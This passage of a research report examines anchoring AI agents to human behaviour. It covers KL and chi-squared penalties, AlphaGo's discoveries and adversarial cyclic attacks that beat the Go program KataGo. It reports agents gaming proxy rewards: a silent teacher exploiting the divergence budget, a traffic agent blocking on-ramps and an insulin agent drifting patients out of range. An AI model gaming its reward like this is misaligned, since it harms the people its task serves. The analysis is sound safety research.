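Allowed 20 nats of divergence, the agent learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier rated an empty reply as neutral, scoring it 0.5 out of 1. The agent used most of its divergence in the first few lines. After several silences, Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added very little divergence. The agent also switched from double to single spacing to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, it moved towards the same strategy, with moderate success.

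GPT-3.5-turbo preferred the original Mixtral teacher to the 20-nat agent in 88.7% of comparisons, and to the 10-nat agent in 84.7%. This model is a weak judge by current standards, but a teacher who says nothing is easy to judge.

A divergence of 10 nats is enough for an agent to always do something that the model of people would do once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a real teacher would keep answering a hesitant student with silence even that often. If they are right, the agent was more than 10 nats from people while staying within 10 nats of the model of people. This counts directly against premise 2, because the anchor let behaviour that people almost never show become common.

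Longer episodes gave no extra protection. With the same total budget, the average divergence per token was lower, but the 10-nat agent produced empty lines about as often as in shorter episodes, and the 20-nat agent produced them more often. The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which was discarded because the agent had learned too little. Silence is also simple to describe for reasons other than maximising the reward, so the experiment does not test whether reward-maximising behaviour is generally simple.

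Other measures of distance can be worse than KL divergence. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outcomes. Under a limit of 0.01, an agent can move 1% of its probability to any action, even actions the reference policy never takes, which a KL limit would forbid. Cohen and colleagues prove that under a total variation limit, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the proxy reward, even if the reference policy imitates people perfectly.

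One proposal is to change the imitator that the agent is kept close to. Suppose three models of a person are all plausible, and they put the chance of some action at 30%, 2% and zero. An ordinary Bayesian imitator takes a weighted average. A pessimistic imitator takes the lowest figure, zero, so an agent with any finite limit on its KL divergence from the imitator can't take that action. The lowest figures for all the actions usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If a correct model of the person is among the plausible ones, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person would. An agent within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the person.

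Cohen and colleagues could not build one to test because the exact calculation is intractable, and they call a practical approximation an open question. A group of separately trained networks might be a start, but they are reluctant to endorse this approach when a mistake could be catastrophic, because the group might miss the possibility that matters.

The pessimistic imitator would make premise 2 much more secure, but it would also make discoveries less likely, because the agent can't take an action if even one plausible model of people rules it out. Its designers accept this limitation and hope for "non-catastrophic, decently-superhuman performance".

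### Penalising states instead of actions

The silent teacher did something odd at the start and then incurred little further penalty. An agent can also cause harm through actions that all look nearly normal. Laidlaw and colleagues studied an agent that gives insulin to simulated diabetes patients, with a proxy reward that puts the cost of insulin ahead of health. Giving slightly less insulin at each step kept the agent close to the reference policy's actions, but over time it took the patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Whether premise 1 holds can therefore depend on whether "behaviour" means the actions or the states they lead to.

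Their remedy penalises differences in how often the two policies visit each state and take each action there. They also recommend replacing KL divergence with χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which is the trained policy's probability divided by the reference policy's, averaged over the trained policy's behaviour, minus 1. It rises much more sharply when the trained policy does things the reference policy rarely does. For an agent that always does what the reference policy does one time in 10,000, the KL divergence is 9.2 and the χ² divergence is 9,999. The penalty uses the square root of the χ² divergence, which is still about 100.

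The table gives the true reward in three of the simulated tasks, where numbers closer to zero are better. Traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 |
| χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
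| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, every agent did far worse than its reference policy. The traffic agent controlled a few automated cars and earned reward for average speed. It learned to block the highway on-ramps, which let highway traffic flow freely while the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so the exploit fits premise 1 well.

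The KL penalty on actions prevented all three collapses, but it clearly improved on the reference policy only in traffic. In that task, the χ² penalty on states and actions achieved 84% of the improvement gained by training on the true reward. It achieved 86% in glucose but only 11% in the pandemic task, where the agent sets lockdown rules. The penalty may not fully explain the low pandemic result, because the proxy reward left out the political cost of the rules. For chatbots that give a single answer, penalising states and penalising actions are equivalent, and χ² did slightly better than KL.

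These results somewhat overstate how well the penalty would work in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at its best penalty strength, chosen using the true reward, which a designer would not have. A follow-up, *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026), found that agents trained this way still visited some states that the reference policy never reached. The second network, which estimates how far apart the two policies are, had received too little training, and training it more thoroughly made such visits much less common.

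Liu and colleagues also propose a stricter approach. They train the agent to do as well as it can under the worst possible true reward that correlates with the proxy to a given degree on the reference policy's behaviour. In their tests this gave the best worst-case results. Its drawback is that it discourages discoveries, because the correlation does not cover states that the reference policy never reaches. The worst-case reward in those states is arbitrarily low, whether a new strategy that reaches them is excellent or disastrous.

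### Repairing the reward or narrowing the penalty

Exploits start with overrated behaviour, so a designer could try to lower its score and drop the anchor. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (Xu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) trains a reward model against an opponent that samples 64 answers and picks the highest-scoring one. Training lowers the score of the opponent's choice relative to an ordinary answer, but the reward model must still predict the recorded human preferences. As a result, high scores that the preferences do not support tend to disappear.

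The test used a summarisation task with models of about 1 billion parameters. Another language model compared each summary with one written by a person.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Wins against human summaries | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

A policy 114 nats from its reference did about as well as one 9 nats away (40.8% against 40.2%), so a large divergence does not by itself mean that a policy has gone wrong. But the extra freedom brought almost no improvement here. In a second task, writing positive endings to film reviews, the pessimistic method did clearly better, scoring 98.3 against 91.8 for the ordinary reward with a KL penalty. Xu and colleagues prove good performance only relative to policies that the preference data covers. A discovery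 well outside the data could still receive a low score.

*GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a method for training image generators, keeps the KL penalty but applies it only where there is reason to doubt the reward. It compares each image's rank within a batch under the proxy reward with its rank under two other reward models, and penalises the roughly 10% of images that the proxy appears to overrate most. It also replaces the reference policy with the current policy from time to time, and gives extra credit to good images that differ from the rest of their group.

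On a test of following detailed prompts, the original generator scored 0.63. Training without a penalty raised this to 0.95, but quality, as scored by HPSv3, a preference model not used in training, fell from 9.70 to 6.73. With an ordinary KL penalty, the HPSv3 score was 10.17, but the prompt score reached only 0.81 after the same number of steps. GARDO also reached 0.95, and its HPSv3 score of 9.27 was only slightly below the original generator's.

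He and colleagues also tested whether the penalty suppresses new abilities. They trained generators to draw between one and nine objects, then asked for ten or eleven, which the original generator almost never managed. The table gives the share of images with the right number of objects.

| Training | 1–9 objects | 10 objects | 11 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 28% | 1% | 1% |
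| KL penalty, β = 0.04 | 41% | 9% | 7% |
| KL penalty, β = 0.01 | 56% | 27% | 15% |
| No penalty | 77% | 28% | 15% |
| GARDO | 77% | 38% | 18% |

Drawing ten objects is new for the generator but not for people, so this experiment is only a rough stand-in for discovery. Still, it compares the same training with and without an anchor, which few studies do. The stronger penalty removed about two-thirds of the ability to draw ten objects. The weaker one removed almost none of it but held back progress on smaller numbers of objects. The amount of novelty lost to an anchor seems to depend heavily on the anchor's strength.

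GARDO did better than training with no penalty, but its added reward for variety may explain some of the gain, because the counting test did not separate the method's parts. Each time GARDO replaces the reference policy, the divergence resets to zero, so the penalty does not limit how far the generator can end up from where it began. GARDO's protection against exploits then comes mainly from disagreement between reward models. An exploit that all of them score highly escapes the penalty, while an excellent image that only the proxy rates correctly incurs it.

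## What Go and chess programs discovered without human games

Go and chess are good tests of premise 3, that superhuman strategies are behaviours people rarely show. The rules determine who wins, so designers need not worry that a strange winning move is an exploit. Researchers can also measure how unusual a program's moves are by comparing them with the large archives of human play in both games.

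In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) estimates that a typical position has about 250 legal moves and a game lasts about 150 moves, which makes it impossible for a computer to check every continuation. Nobody managed to write good enough rules of thumb either, as *Learning to Play* (2026) recounts, so programs had to learn their judgement from recorded games or self-play.

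### How AlphaGo used human games

AlphaGo, built by Google-owned DeepMind, learned from both human games and self-play. Its designers first trained a network by behavioural cloning on 30 million positions from an online Go server. On games held back from training, this imitator picked the expert's move 57% of the time. A second network began as a copy of the imitator and improved by playing earlier versions of itself, with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It won more than 80% of its games against the imitator. A third network, the value network, learned to predict the winner from 30 million self-play positions.

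During a match, AlphaGo combined these networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores one line of play after another from the current position. At each step of a simulated line, the search takes the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(a)+c\,P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(b)}}{1+N(a)}$$

$Q(a)$ is the average value of the positions reached so far through move $a$, $N(a)$ is the number of times the search has tried it, and $c$ is a constant. $P(a)$ is the prior, the probability that a network gave the move before any search. The search tries moves with a high prior first. As visits accumulate, the second term shrinks and the choice comes to depend on the average value. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

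The prior came from the imitator, which Silver and colleagues found worked better in this role than the stronger self-play network, presumably because people consider a varied set of promising moves, whereas reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. The self-play network was the better basis for judging positions. So in AlphaGo the human games made the search broader, the opposite of what one would expect from the argument for a tradeoff.

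### Move 37

In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest professionals. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo left a group of its stones in the lower half of the board and played a move called a shoulder hit on the upper right side, placing a black stone just beneath a lone white one. The move might have made sense in another position, but the commentators could not tell whether it was good in this one. Fan Hui, the European champion, who had lost 5–0 to an earlier version of AlphaGo, said, "I've never seen a human play this move" (*Wired*, quoted in Snell, *The sadness and beauty of a computer that plays Go*).

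Lee took more than 12 minutes to reply. He resigned the game after 211 moves, according to RealKM's *How Google’s AlphaGo beat a Go world champion*. *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026) quotes Lee as saying he had thought of AlphaGo as a calculator of probabilities until this move, which he called creative. AlphaGo won the match 4–1.

Google estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a person would have played Move 37. An agent that always played it would diverge from human play by 9.2 nats in that position. About 325 points on the board were still empty, so a player choosing among them at random would have played the move about 30 times as often as a person would. People's training steered them away from the move, rather than merely leading them to overlook it.

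The estimate measures how surprising the move was, not how good it was. Google gave the same estimate, 1 in 10,000, for Lee's Move 78 in the fourth game, which led to his only win. A person who thinks hard about one position can find a move that a model of human habits rates as very unlikely, so rarity alone does not make a move superhuman. AlphaGo's win also doesn't show how much Move 37 contributed, since the game went on for another 174 moves.

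AlphaGo found Move 37 even though its prior came from human games. The formula above explains how. Suppose a familiar move has a prior of 0.5 and has received every simulation so far, while a rare move has a prior of 0.0001. If the search initially values the two moves equally, it first tries the rare move after about 5,000 simulations. If the positions that follow look better, the move's higher average value leads the search to try it again, and its low prior matters less and less.

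A KL penalty with a fixed β does not fade in this way. Suppose a win is worth 1 and an unusual move raises the chance of winning by 5 percentage points. If humans play that move one time in 10,000, always playing it adds 9.2 nats of KL divergence, so the gain would outweigh the penalty only if β were below about 0.005. Move 37 is good evidence that a program can find moves people don't play, even when it starts from human games and searches with a human prior. It is much weaker evidence about an agent whose final choice is penalised for every departure from human play.

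### One cycle of search and learning

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained without the human games used for earlier versions. Its single network starts with random weights. Given a board position, the network outputs a probability $p(a)$ for each move and a number $v$ between −1 and 1 that predicts who will win.

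To choose a move in training, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds, and turns the visit counts into a new set of probabilities, $\pi(a)$. These usually favour better moves than the network's first guess because the search has looked at what might follow. The program plays a move drawn from $\pi$, does the same for the other side, and continues until the game ends and the rules give a result $z$ of +1 or −1. Training then adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce

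$$\ell=(z-v)^2-\sum_a \pi(a)\ln p(a)+c\,\|\theta\|^2$$

The first term improves the prediction of the winner. The second trains the network to immediately suggest the moves that the search took 1,600 simulations to find, and the third discourages large weights (this $c$ is different from the one in the search). The improved network then guides the next round of searches, which produces better moves to learn from.

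The second term is the behavioural cloning loss, except that the moves to imitate come from the program's own search instead of a person. AlphaGo Zero therefore also learns by imitation, but the search it imitates gets stronger every round, unlike an archive of human games.

A program trained to copy its own search could settle into habits, because the search may never try a move with a tiny prior in 1,600 simulations. AlphaGo Zero counters this by mixing random noise into the prior at the start of each search, with a weight of 25%. The noise raises the prior of only a few moves at a time, but the first training run produced 4.9 million games, so the search could try a great many odd moves.

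In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) turned this into AlphaZero, which learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go separately with almost the same settings. In chess, it won 28 of 100 games against Stockfish, the winner of the 2016 computer championship, and drew the rest. In shogi, it won 90 of 100 games against the leading program, Elmo, and lost 8.

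### Did the human games hold AlphaGo back?

After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee. A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 games to 11 against AlphaGo Master, which had won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, say the new program is powerful because it is no longer "constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

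The ratings below come from a tournament between the programs. They use the Elo scale, on which a player 200 points ahead should win about 75% of the time.

| Version | Learned from human games | Handcrafted inputs | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Yes | Yes | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Yes | Yes | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (2017) | At the start | Yes | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | No | No | 5,185 |

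AlphaGo Zero's 100–0 win over AlphaGo Lee is weak evidence about the effect of human games, because the programs differed in many other ways. AlphaGo Lee had an older network design and used separate networks for choosing moves and judging positions. It also judged positions partly by rollouts, which are fast, rough games played to the end. When Silver and colleagues compared network designs on the same self-play games, the newer design added over 600 Elo points and merging the two networks added about 600 more. Together, these gains equal most of the 1,446-point gap between AlphaGo Lee and the final AlphaGo Zero, although gains from separate tests may not add up exactly. Extra hardware cannot explain the gap, because AlphaGo Zero ran on 4 of Google's AI chips and AlphaGo Lee on 48.

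Master is the fairer comparison. It had the same network design, learning algorithm and search algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, but its training began with human games, and it was 327 points weaker. The human games may explain some of that gap or none of it, because Master also kept the handcrafted inputs and the rollouts. Despite starting from human games, Master became far stronger than human players.

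Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same design as AlphaGo Zero to predict moves in human games, most of them by amateurs, and tested it on professional games. It predicted 54.3% of the professionals' moves, against 49.0% for the self-taught network. Yet the self-taught player became stronger than the human-trained one within 24 hours of training.

This experiment compares imitation with reinforcement learning, so it does not test whether reinforcement learning suffers from a human start. Its prediction figures are more useful for premise 3. In nearly half the professional positions, a network that had never seen a human game gave its highest probability to the move the professional played. A network trained only on human games did so just five percentage points or so more often. The stronger AlphaGo Zero, from the 40-day run, matched the professionals 51.3% of the time,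 slightly more often than the three-day version. Its network was also larger, so better play may not explain the rise, but there is no sign here that the program moves steadily away from human play as it improves. However, the test covers only positions that people reached, and self-play may lead to others where the choices differ more.

Much of the strength also came from search. Without it, AlphaGo Zero's network had a rating of 3,055, slightly below AlphaGo Fan. Search added more than 2,000 points. Some of those points must come from moves that people wouldn't consider, but some come from avoiding mistakes, and match scores cannot separate the two. Premise 3 is true of Move 37, but it is too strong as a description of everything that makes these programs superhuman.

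### Old knowledge and new variations

Much of what AlphaGo Zero learned was already known to human players. Three hours into training, it captured stones greedily, like a human beginner. By 19 hours, it had learned the fundamentals of keeping groups of stones alive and claiming territory. It also rediscovered several joseki, the standard corner sequences that professionals play. It learned some things in a different order from people. Human beginners learn early about the ladder, a capturing sequence of forced moves that can run across the whole board, but AlphaGo Zero learned it only late in training.

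The novelties often grew out of familiar play. At 47 hours of training, the program's favourite corner sequence was the 3-3 invasion, which is common among professionals, but it later preferred a new variation.

In chess, too, Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero discovered common human openings on its own. It found all 12 of the openings that people had played more than 100,000 times each in an online database, and played them often during training. Players who studied its games also noticed distinctive habits, such as often advancing pawns at the edges of the board.

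### Whether people could learn from the programs

The best evidence on whether people can learn what Go programs discover comes from Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*. They analysed more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. To estimate how good each move was, they used a superhuman Go program to compare the chance of winning after the human move with the chance after the program's own choice. This took 58 billion simulated game patterns, about 10,000 for every human move.

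Professionals began to make significantly better decisions after superhuman programs appeared. They also played more novel moves, meaning moves not found earlier in the record, and Shin and colleagues found that novelty then became associated with higher quality. This association is more telling than the increase in novelty, because new moves had not tended to be better before the programs arrived.

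Shin and colleagues say only that the programs *may* have prompted players to abandon traditional strategies, and a historical comparison can hardly support a stronger claim. Their measure also rewards agreement with a program, so a professional who memorised a program's openings would score higher without understanding why the moves work, and might not know how to continue once the opponent left the memorised line. The benefit may also be uneven. According to a *Seoul Shinmun* report (2026), Lee said in a July 2026 lecture that AI had widened the gap between players because the best ones make better use of it.

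Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, 2023) tried to teach AlphaZero's chess ideas directly. They treated a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, a list of numbers that describes how the network represents a position. For each concept, they searched for the simplest direction that met a set of mathematical constraints. They used the search tree as well as the network so that a concept could stand for a plan over several moves instead of a feature of one position.

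To check that a concept was new, Schut and colleagues compared the network's internal activity on AlphaZero's games with its activity on human games, and kept only directions that carried information particular to AlphaZero's games. They also checked that each concept could be taught, by testing whether another AI agent that didn't know it could learn it from examples and use it to choose moves. They turned the concepts that passed both tests into chess puzzles and gave them to four top grandmasters.

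All four grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often after studying examples of its play than before. In one example, most players would capture on the edge of the board with a rook and keep attacking the king. AlphaZero instead withdraws its queen to start regrouping on the other side, the only plan that keeps its advantage. A grandmaster is capable of every part of this plan. Schut and colleagues found that the concepts often combined familiar ideas in ways that break with traditional principles. The researchers suggest that people learn early which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero had no such expectations.

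The study had four players and scored them on agreement with AlphaZero instead of games won, so it is more a demonstration than a measurement. The filter for teachability also selected the ideas people were most likely to learn, so the result leaves open how much of AlphaZero's knowledge they could absorb. But it suggests that people can understand some of what a program finds without human games. An overseer could have learned to follow at least some of these plans, though probably not at the moment AlphaZero first played them.

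### Exact rules and a perfect simulator

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games but still used human knowledge, because its designers gave it the exact rules of Go. Its search depends on these rules, which determine the legal moves, the position each move produces and the winner of any finished game. Because a move has the same consequences in a simulation as in a real match, the program cannot build a strategy on a flaw in the simulator, as the bounding figure might do with the friction under its feet.

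Self-play also needs a great many games. At 0.4 seconds a move and 150 moves a game, one copy of the program would take about nine years to play the 4.9 million games of the three-day run. Many copies can share the work when the games exist only in a computer. It would be much harder to run that many trials with a physical robot in a laboratory, or with a chatbot that needed a person to judge each conversation.

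Even in Go, defining the reward took some care. The scoring rules people use give no clear result if a game stops before the players have settled the boundaries of their territory, and a program that starts with random moves will often stop too early. Silver and colleagues therefore trained with Tromp–Taylor scoring, which gives every final board a definite result, and used the usual Chinese rules in matches. The training reward differed slightly from the real goal, but a program could still raise it only by winning more games, because there was no judge to influence and no measurement to tamper with.

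Silver and Hassabis hoped to apply the approach to other structured problems, such as protein folding and the search for new materials, and Silver later proposed a much broader programme of learning from experience (see "Training systems meant to exceed people"). Few of those problems have rules as complete as Go's. Even an exact reward corrects only the mistakes that come up in training. AlphaGo Zero still only estimates who will win an unfinished game, and opponents have since beaten a similar program with a cyclic attack that steers it into positions it misjudges (see "Blind spots in Go programs trained by self-play").

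## Blind spots in Go programs trained by self-play

A blind spot is a kind of position that a strong program misjudges and an opponent can bring about. KataGo, an open-source Go program, learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does and plays far better than any person. It also has a blind spot that an opponent which loses to amateurs could exploit to beat it in almost every game.

### A correct reward and a wrong judgement

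An exploit depends on a flawed reward, but in a blind spot the reward is accurate. KataGo loses the game and would receive the correct reward of −1, but it misjudges who is winning and chooses bad moves as a result. More training on a flawed reward tends to make an exploit more common, but it can correct a blind spot if the misjudged positions come up, because the reward for them is accurate.

Self-play may never expose a Go program's blind spots. If both copies of the program rate a doomed group of stones as safe, neither will try to capture it, so no game between them will reveal the mistake.

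*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes both kinds of fault. The researchers were training an opponent to find KataGo's blind spots, and it learned to prolong many games to the 900-move limit. These games were scored on the board as it stood, so the opponent could win from positions it would have lost if play had continued. The flaw was in the reward, so the researchers changed it. Counting these games as losses cut their share from 59% to 22%, and penalising them more than any ordinary loss cut it to zero. KataGo's own errors could not be fixed this way, because its reward was already correct.

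### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) built the first opponents of this kind, which they call adversaries, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. An adversary trains much as AlphaZero does, but it plays every game against a copy of KataGo that does not learn. The adversary learns only from its own moves, because the aim is to beat KataGo, not imitate it.

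An ordinary self-play program predicts its opponent's replies with its own network. That would be misleading here, so the adversary's search predicts KataGo's replies by running KataGo's network. The researchers therefore needed a copy of KataGo that they could query, but the adversary had no access to the network's weights. During play, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

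A network that starts with random weights would lose every game against the full KataGo and learn little. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the adversary against early, weak versions of KataGo first, and moved to a stronger one each time its win rate passed a threshold. After reaching the strongest version, they increased KataGo's search, which is measured in visits, roughly the number of simulations KataGo runs before each move. The training went from one visit, which means no search, up to 131,072. KataGo is already superhuman at about 128.

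The more successful adversary used about 14% of the computing power that had gone into KataGo, and less than 2% as many games.

### The pass attack

Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty. Good players often don't finish capturing a surrounded group that cannot survive. Both sides regard it as dead and leave it on the board until the end of the game, when they remove it and count the territory.

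The first adversary took one corner for itself and left stray stones in areas that KataGo controlled. Human players would consider those stones dead. But the Tromp–Taylor rules, which KataGo trained on, score the board as it stands, and an empty area bordered by both colours counts for neither player. KataGo passed, the adversary passed too, and the game ended with the adversary ahead.

The attack worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After its last move on the board, its network estimated a chance of winning above 99.5% and predicted a winning margin of about 135 points, but it was one move away from losing by 86.

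Some observers suspected that KataGo was only following human custom by passing in a game it had won by human standards. Wang and colleagues reply that they had switched off its options for human-style play, and that it lost under the rules it was trained and configured to use. The attack stopped working when KataGo searched with 32 visits, and the adversary lost all 1,000 test games when KataGo was barred from passing while the result could still change.

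### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against KataGo with the ban in place, and it found a much more robust method. In one game they analyse, the adversary plays so badly at first that KataGo's estimated chance of winning passes 90% before move 10. Around move 20, the adversary places a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it with stones that eventually join into a ring. Over more than a hundred moves, the adversary builds a second ring outside KataGo's, cutting off that ring's escape routes.

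Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring of stones with moves that a player with a few months' experience might find, but it played elsewhere and lost the whole group. In games like this, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. The estimate drops sharply shortly before the capture, often just one move before.

| KataGo's visits per move | Adversary's win rate | Games |
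|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 82% | 50 |
| 10,000,000 | 72% | 50 |

These games are against KataGo without the ban on passing, so the ban did not create the weakness. Ten million visits take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

Search offers limited protection because it relies on the same network to judge the positions it reaches. It can correct the network's mistake only by looking far enough ahead to see the capture. Wang and colleagues examined ten games that KataGo lost to an earlier, weaker adversary, going back to the last position from which KataGo could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo found a winning move in eight of these positions. But the final adversary, which had trained against deeper search, set its traps further ahead. In five of its wins against KataGo at a million visits, KataGo could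 not find the right move even with a billion visits.

The adversary was still a weak Go player, with a novice's rank of around 17 kyu on a public server. Amateurs beat it, even though it beats KataGo, which beats professionals.

### A person using the attack unaided

The adversary also won some games against programs it had never trained on, although its search still used KataGo's network to predict their moves. It beat Leela Zero in 6.1% of games and ELF OpenGo in 3.5%, at settings where the best human players almost never win.

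Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the method by studying the adversary's games and then used it without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo bot that was then the strongest program available on the KGS server. Pelrine also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would make a professional almost certain to beat anyone. Pelrine beat Leela Zero and KataGo at 100,000 visits each. Other players have since beaten several more top programs the same way.

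These wins show that a person could describe the weakness, plan a game around it and exploit it in programs from different developers. The adversary had therefore not just memorised a sequence of moves that confuses one network.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network counts the same liberties more than once when a group forms a ring. The network passes information from point to point along a group, and in a ring that information returns to its starting point. If the network then counts the same liberties again, it will greatly overestimate the group's safety. Changing the colour of one stone to break the ring dramatically changes many KataGo networks' evaluations, even though the real situation stays nearly the same. This supports the idea that the ring causes the error, but it does not confirm the double counting.

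### Adversarial training

The obvious defence is to add the missing positions to training. From December 2022, about 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games started from cyclic positions that Wu had selected by hand. By May 2023, the original adversary won only 5.9% of games against a new network without search, and none of 400 when the network used search.

The defence worked only against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, using about half the compute of its original training, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits. It still used a cyclic attack, with the ring in a different part of the board.

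Tseng and colleagues repeated the test on later networks, which had much more of this training. A new cyclic adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits. Wu added positions from that adversary's games to KataGo's training, and the adversary's win rate dropped to 3% against the May 2024 version. Another new adversary, which built a larger, oblong ring, then beat the May 2024 version in 75% of games at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536.

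They also found an attack without a ring. The adversary arranges the stones so that KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, expecting to capture one back. But the recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits, although it rarely worked against much deeper search. KataGo's network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves, so it had the information to avoid the mistake.

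### Repeated rounds and a different network

In a second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each of nine rounds, 18% of KataGo's training games were against the adversary and the rest were self-play. KataGo quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each adversary at 256 visits. But the final adversary won 42% of games against the final KataGo at 65,536 visits.

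This defence did make some attacks harder. A separate adversary, from outside the nine rounds, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them, so more rounds might work if researchers could find attacks more efficiently. But every adversary in the nine rounds used some form of ring, and KataGo had to learn each variation nearly afresh, whereas a person who could defend against one could almost certainly defend against them all.

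The third defence used a different type of network. KataGo's convolutional network combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, so it might evaluate a large ring poorly. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly, entirely by its own self-play. It reached the level of top professionals, but an adversary trained against it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The vulnerability appeared early in training and showed no sign of shrinking as the transformer grew stronger.

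The table gives win rates for cyclic adversaries trained or retrained against each program. A dash means that the researchers gave no figure.

| Program under attack | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 (no defence) | 97% | – |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | – |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% |

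The adversary for the May 2024 version of KataGo was better than the one for the December 2023 version, so the rise between the two does not mean that KataGo became easier to beat. The newer adversary won 35% of games against the December version at 65,536 visits, compared with 27% for the earlier one.

A mixed design has done better against the original attack. Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, put transformer layers between convolutional ones. In games started from 24 openings that already contained a ring, the original cyclic adversary won 70.4% against a purely convolutional network and 23.9% against the mixed one. But they did not train a new adversary against the mixed network, a test that every other defence failed.

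These experiments also do not show how the KataGo networks of 2025 and 2026 would fare. In May 2024, KataGo began releasing larger and stronger networks, which Tseng and colleagues did not attack. Results up to then give little reason to expect that strength alone would protect them.

### Would a human prior have helped?

People handle these positions easily. Tseng and colleagues call a program "human-robust" if a person of ordinary skill could not reliably do much better by taking over from it at well-chosen moments. None of the defended programs met this standard, because an amateur can beat the cyclic attacks by capturing the small group inside the ring in time.

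An anchor to human play could therefore have been very effective. When KataGo's network rates almost every move as a near-certain win, the ratings differ so little that even a weak anchor would decide the choice. Suppose a win is worth 1, people defend the ring nine times as often as they play elsewhere, and the network estimates the chance of winning at 99% if it defends and 99.5% if it plays elsewhere. Under a KL penalty with β = 0.01, the odds of defending fall only from 9 to about 5.5. The program would usually save the group even though its network's estimates miss the danger.

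Something similar may have happened by accident. At one stage in its training, Wang and colleagues' adversary consistently beat later KataGo networks playing without search, but won less and less often against a very early one. They think the early network did better because it made many unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead, as human beginners do, and not because it judged the positions any better. This habit loses points that matter in a close game but hardly matter against an opponent that has given away most of the board.

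In practice, though, the anchor would be a network trained on human games. Rings are very uncommon in normal play, so the network would see few examples of people defending them. People probably do well because they can count a group's liberties in a position they have never seen, but a network that copies their moves may not learn to count. Cohen and colleagues identified this gap between people and a model of people, and here it appears in a game with a perfect reward.

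Ju and colleagues' experiment gives some direct evidence. Both of their networks learned without self-play, from a million games between strong amateurs and professionals on the Tygem server, and the convolutional one still lost most of its games from the ring openings. Ju and colleagues also measured the error in each network's prediction of who would own the disputed stones, on a scale with a maximum of 4. In 11 of the 24 games, the convolutional network's error was above 3.6, so it was almost certain of the wrong answer where a beginner would have judged correctly.

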